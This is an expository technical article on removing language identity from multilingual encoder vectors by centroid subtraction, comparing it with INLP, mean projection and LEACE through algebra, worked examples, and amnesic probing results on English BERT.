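# Removing language identity from multilingual encoders by centroid subtraction: a test of what probes depend on

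## Multilingual encoders, probes and the problem of language identity

Centroid subtraction is a way of removing language identity, meaning whatever reveals which language a text is in, from the vectors that a multilingual encoder computes. A multilingual encoder is a neural network that turns sentences in different languages into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. The average vector for a language is called its centroid. The Spanish and Hindi centroids differ enough that a simple classifier can identify the language of a sentence from its vector alone. Subtracting each language's centroid from all of that language's vectors removes the difference between the averages. Engineers use this operation to help search systems match a question in one language with a document in another. Researchers who study what neural networks represent use it to test whether a measurement that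 worked before still works after language identity is removed.

### From text to vectors

An encoder first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then gives each token a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates every vector using the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". The vector for a token or a sentence at a given layer is called its representation.

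The original experiments on centroid subtraction used two encoders, mBERT (multilingual BERT) and XLM-R (XLM-RoBERTa). mBERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Its training text was Wikipedia in 104 languages, which all share one vocabulary of about 120,000 word pieces. It was trained to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens from the rest, and to judge whether one sentence follows another in a text. XLM-R dropped the second task and used far more text, two terabytes from the web in 100 languages. Both encoders had more training text for some languages than for others, and *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) therefore treats differences between languages with caution, since they may reflect the amount of training text.

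Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) point out in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* that mBERT receives no marker for the language of its input, and that no part of its training explicitly encourages similar vectors for a sentence and its translation. Any separation between languages is a by-product of training. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, suspect that the sentence-pair task strengthens this separation in mBERT, because two sentences in different languages are unlikely to appear next to each other in a text.

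Both encoders are old by the standards of the field. According to *mmBERT* (2025), however, XLM-R was still the best massively multilingual encoder six years after its release, and the mmBERT models, trained on 3 trillion tokens, were the first to improve on it significantly.

Sentences differ in length, so they yield different numbers of token vectors, but most classifiers need one vector of fixed size. The usual solution is mean pooling, which averages the token vectors element by element. If a three-token sentence has the token vectors (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2), its sentence vector is (2, 2). The order of the token vectors doesn't affect the average, so the sentence vector can contain information about word order only if the encoder's layers have already stored it in the token vectors.

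### What a probe shows

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a fixed encoder's representation of it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this setup with two functions. The encoder f produces a representation f_l(x) of the text x at layer l, and the probe g maps f_l(x) to a prediction of a property z, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Researchers train g on labeled examples and report its accuracy on new ones.

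High accuracy shows that the property can be read out of the representation, but not that the encoder uses it, because f and g are trained separately and the score of g does not measure what the later layers of f do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, mention "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never uses. A probe will still detect this information. Belinkov's review describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. A model had nothing to gain from tracking the property, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the model's representations. Determining whether a model uses a property requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, which removes the property and measures how the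 model's behavior changes.

Low accuracy does not prove that information is missing from a vector, since the probe may be too weak to extract it. A very powerful probe can memorize its training examples, so its high accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned by itself rather than what the vector contains. Researchers therefore prefer small probes, often linear ones, which only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the vector and compare the totals.

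### Language identity as a confound

Suppose someone wants to know whether an encoder represents word order, and trains a probe on sentences in Spanish, Russian, Hindi and Japanese. Spanish and Russian usually put the verb between the subject and the object, while Hindi and Japanese usually put it last. The labels come from the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database of the properties of more than 2,600 languages. Dominant word order is a language-level property, meaning that each language has one value, so every Spanish sentence gets the label "verb in the middle", even if it has no object.

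If the probe scores 99%, the encoder may represent the position of the verb in a form that Hindi and Japanese share, or the probe may have learned to recognize the four languages and assign an answer to each. Testing it on new Spanish sentences cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the sentences are still recognizable as Spanish. The data would equally support the conclusion that the encoder represents whether a language's English name begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. This is true of Hindi and Japanese but not of Russian or Spanish, so a probe for that property would have exactly the same labels and score.

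The worry is practical because a sentence's language is very easy to recognize from its vector. Libovický and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 73 languages apart from mean-pooled mBERT vectors, and at the best layer it was right 96.0% of the time. FastText, a dedicated language-identification tool, reached 91.8% after training on the same data. Sentence vectors from later models also reflect language. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) plots those from multilingual-e5-large, a popular encoder for search, and they form clear clusters by language. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) took text vectors from models without any further training and compared them across 18 languages. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence was closer to one with a different meaning in the same language than to its own translation.

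Testing a probe on languages outside its training set only partly solves the problem, because those languages may resemble the ones it was trained on. Östling and Kurfalı (2023), in *Language Embeddings Sometimes Contain Typological Generalizations*, give the example of a classifier that correctly predicts that Dutch puts adjectives before nouns. The classifier may be detecting adjective order in the vectors, or only that Dutch has a vocabulary like that of German, which was in the training set and has the same order. Östling and Kurfalı studied vectors for whole languages, which models learned from Bible translations in 1,295 languages. They excluded from the training set any language that shared a family or a large geographical area with the test language, or was likely to be in contact with it. With these exclusions, they found no sign of linguistic generalization in the vectors from several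 earlier studies or in most of their own models, but they did find it in a few of their models.

Few sentence-level experiments could follow such a rule. *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?* (Choenni and Shutova, 2020), for example, probes for typological properties in fourteen languages, all Indo-European, so the rule would leave no training data. Centroid subtraction instead changes the vectors and keeps the same languages.

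### The additive hypothesis and centroid subtraction

The idea behind centroid subtraction goes back to an experiment by Pires and colleagues. They reasoned that if mBERT's vector space is truly multilingual, the difference between the vectors of a sentence and its translation should depend on the two languages and not on the sentence. They averaged this difference over 5,000 pairs of English and German sentences, added the average to each English vector, and looked for the nearest German vector. In all but the lowest layers, this was the correct translation more than half the time. Accuracy followed a similar pattern across layers for English with Russian and Hindi with Urdu. It dipped again in the last few layers, possibly because the network needs information about the language to fill in a missing word.

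Libovický and colleagues turned this into a general hypothesis. A sentence vector x in language ℓ is the sum of two parts:

x = a_ℓ + n

Here a_ℓ is the language part, which is the same or nearly the same for every sentence in the language, and n is the language-neutral part, which carries the meaning. Their earlier paper, *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), describes language identity as approximately "a constant shift in the representation space".

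Nobody can observe a_ℓ directly, so the centroid stands in for it. Take N sentences x_1, …, x_N in language ℓ and compute their mean,

μ_ℓ = (x_1 + … + x_N) / N

and then replace every vector in that language by

x′ = x − μ_ℓ

Centroid subtraction, or centering, subtracts the mean of a language's vectors from each of them, so that every language's vectors average to zero. Libovický and colleagues explain that the mean should capture the language because function words such as "the" and "of" occur in many English sentences and so weigh heavily in the average, while the words that give each sentence its meaning vary and largely cancel out.

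Under the additive hypothesis, the mean μ_ℓ is a_ℓ plus the average of the language-neutral parts in the sample, so subtracting it can remove content as well as language identity. If the Spanish sample consists of news reports and the Hindi sample of recipes, the subtraction removes news from one and cooking from the other along with the language. Libovický and colleagues estimated their centroids from about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per language, which makes chance variation small but does not correct for differences in what the Wikipedias cover.

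One test of the constant-shift hypothesis is to pick out a sentence's translation from 3,000 candidates by closeness alone. With mean-pooled mBERT vectors, Libovický and colleagues got this right 77.6% of the time on average over 30 language pairs, and 83.8% after centering. For XLM-R, the figures were 88.3% and 92.3%. A constant shift therefore accounts for some of the distance between languages, but not all of it, because a linear map, which can also rotate and stretch the space, did better. Fitted to a modest number of translated sentences, it reached 98.3% for mBERT and 99.6% for XLM-R.

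Recent work still treats language identity as a constant offset. *SHIFT* (2026) uses centering as a baseline for three current search encoders. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to InternVL3.5-14B, a model that handles images as well as text. The subtraction reduced the average cosine similarity between unrelated items in two different languages from 0.65 to 0.0006, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. That drop is nearly automatic, since vectors that average to zero cannot all point in one direction. The margin by which translations were more similar than unrelated items is more informative, and it grew from 0.18 to 0.66. However, this improvement cannot all be attributed to removing language identity. High similarity between unrelated items in *different* languages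 suggests that the languages' centroids share a component, and the subtraction removes it together with whatever sets each language apart.

Subtracting the right centroid requires already knowing the language, a limitation that matters for everything built on the method. Libovický and colleagues call centering an "oracle experiment" for this reason, and concede that in a sense it *adds* information about the language to the vector.

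Other erasure methods need labels only during fitting, and then apply the same transformation to every vector. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers do no better than guessing. Mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), removes the directions that join the group means in a single step. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula for the smallest change to the vectors that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the property.

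### Three questions about an edited vector

After any of these edits, a researcher can ask whether the language can still be decoded, whether an existing probe still works, and whether the model behaves differently. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Testing whether the language can still be decoded requires training a new language classifier on the edited vectors. A classifier trained on the original vectors may fail after the edit only because the languages have moved, even if they are still separable.

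The distinction between frozen and retrained probes also applies to probes for other properties. A frozen probe is trained on the original representations and tested, unchanged, on the edited ones, while a retrained probe is both trained and tested on edited representations. *Cross-neutralising* (Choenni and Shutova, 2020) used frozen probes for its typological properties. As a simplified example, suppose each vector is a single number, with Spanish sentences between 3 and 5 and Hindi sentences between −3 and −1. A probe that answers "verb in the middle" for anything above 1 and "verb last" otherwise is always right. The centroids are 4 and −2, so subtracting them puts both languages between −1 and 1. The frozen probe then answers "verb last" for every sentence, which is right for Hindi and wrong for Spanish.

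This failure shows that the probe depended on the offset between the two languages, but it doesn't establish whether the vectors still hold information about word order, because the frozen probe can't use information stored elsewhere. Real vectors have hundreds of other coordinates, and a retrained probe can use all of them. If a retrained probe succeeds where the frozen one failed, the vectors still hold information about word order, and the frozen probe's decision boundary was in the wrong place.

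Neither kind of probe shows whether editing the vectors changes the model's behavior. To test that, researchers have to put the edited vectors back into the network, run the remaining layers, and compare the output with the original output, for example by counting how many hidden words the encoder still predicts correctly. If the vectors feed a search system directly, researchers need to compare the document rankings instead.

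## What each erasure method removes, in algebra

Centroid subtraction, INLP, mean projection and LEACE all bring the languages' average vectors together. They differ in what else they remove and in whether the person editing a vector must know which language it came from.

To compare the methods, suppose an encoder produces vectors of only two numbers, axis 1 and axis 2, and half of the sentences are in language A and half in language B. On axis 1, A has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. On axis 2, both languages have the same distribution, with a mean of 0. Within each language, the values on both axes are normally distributed and independent of each other. The best single cut-off on axis 1 is about 2.3. Labelling every sentence above it A and every sentence below it B is correct 87% of the time.

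In the formulas, μ_j is the centroid of group j, p_j is the share of all sentences that belong to group j, and μ is the grand mean, the average over all sentences together:

μ = p_1 μ_1 + … + p_k μ_k

The example has the centroids (4, 0) and (0, 0) and the grand mean (2, 0).

### Centroid subtraction

In this notation, centroid subtraction is x′ = x − μ_j. In the example, it subtracts 4 from the first number of every sentence in A and leaves B unchanged. Both languages now have a mean of 0 on axis 1, but A still has a standard deviation of 1 and B of 3. Because every sentence in a language shifts by the same amount, the distances between them stay the same, and the vectors keep all their dimensions.

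Because the edit depends on the label, the vector (2, 0) becomes (−2, 0) if the sentence is in A and stays (2, 0) if it is in B. *SHIFT* includes a baseline that centers queries and documents by language, so a search engine built this way would have to identify the language of every query first. Another of its baselines, Language Information Removal, removes the few directions that account for most of the total squared length of each language's vectors, so it loses dimensions as well as requiring the label.

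### Iterative nullspace projection

INLP starts from a linear classifier. For each language, the classifier has a list of weights, which it multiplies with the numbers in x and adds up to get a score. Stacked as rows, these lists form a matrix W, and Wx is the list of scores. Only the part of x that lies along the rows of W affects the scores. The vectors with no such part, those for which Wx = 0, make up the nullspace of W, and projecting x onto the nullspace deletes everything the classifier used. With two languages, a single row of weights w is enough, and the projection is

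x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

where w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries.

INLP repeats this step with new classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each classifier's direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the whole sequence equals a single projection onto the subspace perpendicular to all of these directions.

One round is rarely enough, because the direction that best separates two groups may differ from the one that joins their centroids. Suppose the centroids in the example stay at (4, 0) and (0, 0), but both languages have a standard deviation of 1 on each axis and a correlation of 0.8 between the axes. Axis 2 has the same mean in both languages, but a classifier can use it to cancel variation on axis 1 that is unrelated to language. The best classifier therefore computes axis 1 minus 0.8 times axis 2. Projecting out that direction leaves the centroids 2.5 apart,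 and a new classifier is right about 83% of the time. A second round removes the only remaining dimension, leaving the zero vector.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* identifies another cause of repeated rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues mainly used support vector machines, classifiers that look for the widest gap between two groups. When the groups are separable, only the points on the edge of each group determine the direction of that gap. Removing that direction guarantees that no classifier can separate the groups perfectly, but one could still separate them with a single mistake.

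Repeated rounds can remove many dimensions when there are many languages, because each round can remove up to one direction per language. With the 73 languages that Libovický and colleagues classified, ten rounds could remove 730 of mBERT's 768 dimensions.

### Mean projection

Mean projection uses the centroids to find the direction, so it doesn't need a classifier. For two groups, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* sets

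w = μ_1 − μ_2

and applies the same projection formula as INLP. The difference between the centroids is w itself, and projecting w along w gives zero, so the two centroids coincide after a single step.

With k groups there are at most k − 1 independent directions between the centroids, and mean projection removes all of them. For the 104 languages of mBERT, that is at most 103 of 768 dimensions. The implementation needs some care. Taking the original differences one at a time and projecting each out doesn't work unless they are perpendicular, since a later projection can bring back part of what an earlier one removed. The solution is to recompute the centroids after each step, or to remove the whole set of directions at once:

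x′ = x − U Uᵀ x

where the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span all the differences between centroids.

No projection of this kind can bring the centroids together while removing less, because mapping two centroids to the same point requires deleting the difference between them. INLP must also remove these directions if it runs until the centroids coincide, and anything else it removes is unnecessary for that purpose. The surplus can be large. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) applied 240 projections with INLP and twelve with mean projection to remove twelve coarse word classes from English BERT.

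In the first example, mean projection sets axis 1 to zero for every sentence. This makes the languages indistinguishable, but it also removes any other information on axis 1. If longer sentences had higher values on axis 1 within each language, centroid subtraction would preserve that pattern and mean projection would delete it.

### The equal-means theorem

*LEACE* proves that bringing the centroids together is exactly the right goal for linear classifiers, although groups with the same mean can still differ in many other ways. The theorem covers predictors of the form b + Wx, where b is a list of constants. Under this theorem, every group has the same mean if and only if no such predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The loss is a number that is lower when the predictions are better, and the usual choice is cross-entropy, which penalizes a classifier for giving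 a low probability to the correct answer.

The proof that equal means are sufficient works for any loss that is convex in the scores, which means that the graph of the loss curves upward or is straight. Jensen's inequality says that for such a function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average. Apply this to the sentences of group j:

E[L(b + WX, j) | Z = j] ≥ L(b + W μ_j, j)

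Here X is the vector of a random sentence, Z is its group, L is the loss, and E[… | Z = j] is the average over group j. If all the centroids equal μ, the right-hand side is L(b + Wμ, j). The scores b + Wμ are the same for every sentence, so they are a constant guess. The linear predictor does no better than this guess in any group, and so no better overall.

For the other direction, suppose that a constant guess is the best that any linear predictor can do. Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess gives each group a probability equal to its share p_j. If this guess is optimal, no small change in the weights can reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero at W = 0. For the weights that belong to group j, the derivative is

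E[(p_j − 1_j) X] = p_j μ − p_j μ_j

where 1_j is 1 for sentences in group j and 0 for all others. This is zero only if μ_j = μ.

Centroid subtraction and mean projection therefore both achieve linear erasure on the sentences used to compute the centroids. On new sentences the erasure is approximate, because a centroid computed from n sentences differs from the true mean by roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. For language B in the example, the typical error on axis 1 is 0.3 with 100 sentences and less than 0.01 with 100,000.

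The theorem limits the loss but not the accuracy. After centroid subtraction, both languages in the example have a mean of 0 on axis 1, yet a linear rule that predicts "B" for values above 1.57 and "A" otherwise is still right 62% of the time. Training with cross-entropy won't find this rule, because a classifier that gives B a higher probability as the value rises also gives B a low probability at strongly negative values, and so incurs a high loss on the many B sentences there.

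Outliers can make the gap between loss and accuracy extreme. Suppose language A has 99 sentences with the value −1 and one with the value 99, while language B has 100 sentences with the value 0. Both languages average exactly zero, but a cut-off at −0.5 classifies 199 of the 200 sentences correctly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* acknowledges this weakness of mean projection and offers a variant that replaces each mean with a Tukey median, a central point chosen so that every plane through it leaves a good number of points on both sides. The variant guarantees that a linear classifier will make at least a certain number of mistakes, but for 100,000 points in 768 dimensions that minimum is only about 130. Tukey medians also take so long to compute in high dimensions that the paper recommends ordinary mean projection in practice.

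The original INLP paper defined linear guarding, its name for linear erasure, as the condition that no linear classifier is more accurate than a guess based on the proportions of the groups. Equal means do not guarantee this, but they do guarantee that no linear classifier achieves a lower convex loss than the best constant guess. This is why a probe trained in the usual way ends up near chance.

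### LEACE

Many transformations give all groups the same mean. LEACE finds the one that moves the vectors least, in average squared distance, among affine transformations, which multiply a vector by a fixed matrix and add a fixed constant. It works in three steps. The first, called whitening, rotates and rescales the vectors so that, over all sentences together, they vary equally in every direction without correlations. The second step removes the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the labels, and the third undoes the whitening. As a formula,

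x′ = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where W is now the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the directions that covary with the labels. Since the formula measures x from the grand mean, the edit leaves the grand mean in place.

For two groups, the formula simplifies in a way that shows how LEACE is related to the other projections. Let δ be the difference between the centroids, and let v = Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors. The direction v is the one that a least-squares classifier would use. LEACE then computes

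x′ = x − (v·(x − μ) / v·δ) δ

It uses the classifier's direction v to calculate how far to move each vector, but moves it along δ, the line between the centroids. INLP with a least-squares classifier would use v for both in its first round, and mean projection uses δ for both.

In the variant with correlated axes, mean projection sets axis 1 to 0 for every sentence, with an average squared change of 9. LEACE sets it to 2 plus 0.8 times axis 2, with an average squared change of 4.36. It keeps the part of axis 1 that axis 2 predicts, because that part adds no information about the language. When the axes are uncorrelated, as in the first example, LEACE sets axis 1 to the grand mean of 2 for every sentence.

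LEACE and mean projection nevertheless lose the same information. Each maps two vectors to the same point exactly when the vectors differ only along directions that join centroids. A linear formula can therefore convert either method's output into the other's, so a retrained linear probe can do equally well on both. The difference in distance matters for a frozen probe and for the later layers of a network, since neither has been adjusted to the edited vectors.

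LEACE can edit a new vector without a label, so it is practical inside a running model. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, fitted it to language labels in Llama3.1-8B, gemma3-4b and Qwen3-4B, using 2,560 sentences in each of twelve languages. They fitted LEACE to sentence vectors, which were weighted averages of token vectors, and applied it to the token vectors. Applying an affine transformation to every token vector and then averaging gives the same result as transforming the average, so the theorem still covers the sentence vectors of the twelve languages. It does not cover individual tokens, whose means may differ, or languages outside the fitting data. In a plot of the edited vectors, sentences from six such languages still formed loose clusters.

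The four methods compare as follows for k languages.

| Method | Language label needed to edit a new vector? | Dimensions lost | Guarantee | Variation within a language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid subtraction | Yes | None | Equal means on the data that supplied the centroids | Unchanged |
| INLP | No | Up to k per round | None in advance; the rounds stop when a new classifier fails | Lost in every removed direction |
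| Mean projection | No | At most k − 1 | Equal means on the fitting data | Lost in the directions between centroids |
| LEACE | No | At most k − 1 | Equal means on the fitting data, with the smallest affine change | Lost in part; what other dimensions predict linearly remains |

### The smallest edit when the language is known

Centroid subtraction uses information that the projections don't have, and so it can get away with smaller changes. How small can they be? Suppose an editor knows the language of every sentence and may move each vector anywhere, as long as all languages end up with the same mean m. Write X′ for the edited vector. Squared length is a convex function, so Jensen's inequality applies again:

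E[‖X′ − X‖² | Z = j] ≥ ‖E[X′ − X | Z = j]‖² = ‖m − μ_j‖²

The left side is the average squared distance that the vectors of language j move, and the right side is the squared length of their average move. The two are equal only if every vector in the language moves by the same amount in the same direction. Adding m − μ_j to every vector is therefore the way to give the language the mean m with the smallest average squared distance.

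It remains to choose m. The average cost over all languages is the sum of the terms p_j ‖m − μ_j‖², and a weighted sum of squared distances is smallest at the weighted mean of the points. That mean is μ, so the smallest edit is

x′ = x − μ_j + μ

This is centroid subtraction followed by adding back the grand mean. By the equal-means theorem, no smaller edit achieves linear erasure, even with full knowledge of the labels. In the first example, the edit moves A down by 2 and B up by 2, for an average squared change of 4.

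Centroid subtraction as Libovický and colleagues define it omits the last term, which corresponds to choosing m = 0. The cost then rises to

Σ p_j ‖μ_j‖² = Σ p_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² + ‖μ‖²

In the example, A moves by 4 and B does not move, so the average squared change is 8 instead of 4. The extra ‖μ‖² comes from shifting every sentence by −μ. Because this shift is the same for all languages, it does not remove any differences between them.

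A retrained linear probe can cancel the shift by adjusting its constant term. A frozen probe cannot, so its score changes by −w·μ on every sentence, where w is its list of weights. In the earlier one-number example, plain centroid subtraction left Spanish and Hindi entirely below the word-order probe's cut-off of 1, so the probe got all of Hindi right and all of Spanish wrong. Adding back the grand mean, which is 1 in that example, puts both languages between 0 and 2. If the values are spread evenly, the probe then gets half of each language right. Overall accuracy is 50% either way, but a researcher who looked only at the first result might conclude that erasure harms Spanish and spares Hindi, when the difference between the languages comes from leaving out the grand mean.

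EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, derives the same edit differently in a note on Oracle LEACE, where "oracle" means that the correct label is available for every vector. The method predicts each vector from its label by least squares, subtracts the prediction, and adds a constant to keep the overall mean unchanged. When the labels are groups, the best prediction is the group's centroid, so the result is x − μ_j + μ. EleutherAI also proves that this edit is the smallest however the dimensions are weighted, not only in ordinary distance. With two groups, the smaller one moves further. If 90% of the sentences are Spanish and 10% Hindi, the Spanish vectors move a tenth of the distance between the centroids and the Hindi vectors move nine tenths.

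In a companion note, EleutherAI considers edits that don't use the label but can be any function of the vector, including a nonlinear one. The smallest such edit uses the probability of each language given the vector in place of the label. For the first example, its size is about 6.5, between 4 for the edit that uses the label and 9 for LEACE, which is restricted to affine functions. If the language could always be determined from the vector, the probabilities would equal the labels, and the edit would be identical to centroid subtraction with the grand mean added back.

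### Linear and nonlinear erasure

Linear erasure limits what a classifier can learn from weighted sums. Nonlinear erasure is a stronger condition, under which no classifier can predict the language. It requires the languages to have the same distribution, not just equal means.

After centroid subtraction, the first example satisfies the weaker condition but not the stronger one. Both languages have a mean of 0 on axis 1, but A's sentences are generally closer to 0. A classifier that labels values within 1.57 of 0 as "A" and all others as "B" is right for 88% of A's sentences and 60% of B's, or 74% overall. This rule needs two cut-offs, so a linear classifier can't express it, but a small neural network could learn it easily.

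Mean projection and LEACE remove this cue, but only because the difference in spread lies on the axis they delete. If B had also been more spread out than A on axis 2, that difference would have survived all four methods, since the means on axis 2 are already equal.

Even a classifier that appears to be linear can use nonlinear cues. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) call vectors guarded if the best linear classifier of the erased property lowers cross-entropy by less than a chosen ε compared with a constant guess. They then consider a second classifier, trained on guarded vectors for a different task. If the property and the task each have two possible values, they prove that this classifier's answers cannot reveal the property, under simplifying assumptions about the probabilities it can output. Its answers can reveal the property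 when the task has more than two possible values.

Their counterexample has four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Spanish sentences lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and Hindi sentences lie near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both centroids are (0, 0), so the languages are linearly erased. A classifier with one answer for each quadrant computes a weighted sum as the score for each answer and picks the highest. Its choice identifies the quadrant, and therefore the language. Earlier work had assumed that a linear output layer could not recover a linearly erased property. The scores themselves don't reveal it, but picking the highest is a nonlinear step. This matters for experiments that put edited vectors back into mBERT, because its output layer chooses among all the word pieces in its vocabulary.

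Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extend the equal-means theorem to polynomial classifiers. A quadratic classifier, which can also use squares and products of the numbers in a vector, does no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have equal means and equal covariances. For cubic classifiers, the groups must also have equal third moments, which describe how lopsided a distribution is, and each further degree adds a condition. Their method QLEACE makes the means and covariances equal with the smallest possible change. In the first example, it would give both languages a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 on axis 1 by stretching A to twice its width and shrinking B to two thirds. No classifier could then tell the languages apart, because a normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance. Text vectors need not be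 normal, so their higher moments may still differ. A simpler related method divides each centered vector by the standard deviations of its language. Yamamoto and colleagues mention it as an earlier way of removing language from multilingual encoders.

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train a projection to match the groups' whole distributions. The training minimizes a measure of the distance between the projected groups, which is zero only if their distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, trading more complete erasure against preserving other information. Because training may not make the means exactly equal, one version applies LEACE first. Like the linear projections, the trained projection can be applied to any vector without knowing its label. Saillenfest and Lemberger still describe nonlinear erasure as largely an open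 problem.

### How an edit can add information about the language

INLP, mean projection and LEACE compute the edited vector from the original vector alone, so two sentences with the same vector before the edit have the same vector after it, whatever their languages. By the data processing inequality, such an edit can remove information about the language but cannot add any.

Centroid subtraction offers no such protection, because its output depends on the label as well as the vector. Suppose the vectors are single numbers that can only be 0 or 2. In language A the two values are equally common, while in language B three quarters of the sentences have the value 0. The best classifier labels 0 as B and 2 as A, which is correct 62.5% of the time if the languages are equally common. The centroids are 1 for A and 0.5 for B. After subtraction, A's sentences have the values −1 and 1, and B's have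 −0.5 and 1.5. The means are now equal, so the linear signal is gone, but the languages no longer share any values, so a nonlinear classifier can identify the language every time.

EleutherAI warns of this effect, which it calls backfiring, in its note on Oracle LEACE. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on vectors edited this way often became better at predicting the erased property than networks trained on the original data. Quirke and Belrose saw the same with QLEACE on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs. QLEACE slowed learning at first in two modern kinds of image network, but after about 16 passes through the training data, the loss fell sharply and ended below that of networks trained on unedited images. They attribute this to the fixed limits on pixel values, which confine all the images to a box. QLEACE transforms each class differently,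 which slants the box differently for each one, and a sufficiently powerful network can learn to recognize the resulting shapes. LEACE, which treats all classes alike, made learning harder for every network they tried.

The less information about language a multilingual encoder's vectors contain, the more centroid subtraction can add. If the language can be identified from the original vectors nearly every time, as with mBERT, subtraction can add little, and a nonlinear classifier that succeeds afterward may be using information that was there from the start. The risk of adding information is greater for closely related languages or short texts, whose vectors overlap more.

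EleutherAI expects Oracle LEACE to be most useful for models that are already trained and stay fixed, because they cannot adapt to the traces it leaves. The same applies to a frozen probe. A retrained nonlinear probe can adapt, so its success on centered vectors could come from the encoder's own information about the language or from the label used in the subtraction.

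## Amnesic probing of English BERT and its controls

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses the properties that probes find in its vectors. They removed a linguistic property from the vectors of English BERT, passed the edited vectors to the part of the network that predicts words, and measured how much worse the predictions became. If BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse when that information is removed.

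### Removing a property before the output layer

The encoder was BERT-base, whose last layer gives each token a vector of 768 numbers. An output layer converts this vector into a probability for each of 30,522 word pieces. Elazar and colleagues ran INLP on the last-layer vectors of 100,000 labeled tokens. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses. They stopped when a new classifier scored at most one percentage point above the share of the most common label. They then applied the projection that removes all the deleted directions to the vectors, and fed the results to the unchanged output layer.

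They did this separately for six properties. The 41 dependency labels give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. There were two sets of part-of-speech tags, a coarse set of 12, with classes such as noun and verb, and a fine set of 45, which also separates singular from plural nouns. Named-entity labels mark the names of people, places and organizations. The last two properties were whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

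The main measure was accuracy, the share of tokens for which BERT ranks the correct word first. Accuracy misses any change below the top of the ranking, so Elazar and colleagues also calculated the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after the edit:

D = Σ P(v) log (P(v) / Q(v))

Here P(v) is the probability of word piece v before the edit, Q(v) is its probability afterward, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero if the probabilities don't change. If BERT assigned one word piece a probability of 1 before the edit and assigned all word pieces equal probability afterward, D would be about 10.3 with natural logarithms.

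### The random-direction and selectivity controls

Deleting hundreds of directions from a vector is likely to hurt predictions whatever those directions contain. The random-direction control measures this general damage by removing as many random directions as INLP removed. If random removal does as much harm as INLP, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.

Even if INLP does more harm, the cause may be the loss of information that merely correlates with the property. A word's position in the sentence, for example, is related to its grammatical function, so removing dependency labels may also remove information about position. The selectivity control checks for this by giving the correct labels back. Elazar and colleagues attached 32 extra numbers to each edited vector, with a different set for each label, and trained the output layer to use them while the rest of BERT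 stayed fixed. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the labels is enough to explain the damage; otherwise, INLP must have removed other useful information too.

Recovery is weaker evidence than failure to recover. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, INLP may have removed unrelated information that the output layer doesn't need once it has the labels. The extra training also helps by itself, since adding labels to *unedited* vectors and training in the same way raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Complete recovery therefore means reaching about 97% or 98%, not the original 94%.

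### Results with INLP

In the first set of experiments, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so accuracy starts high. All values except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, unedited | After INLP | After random removal | After INLP, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
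| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

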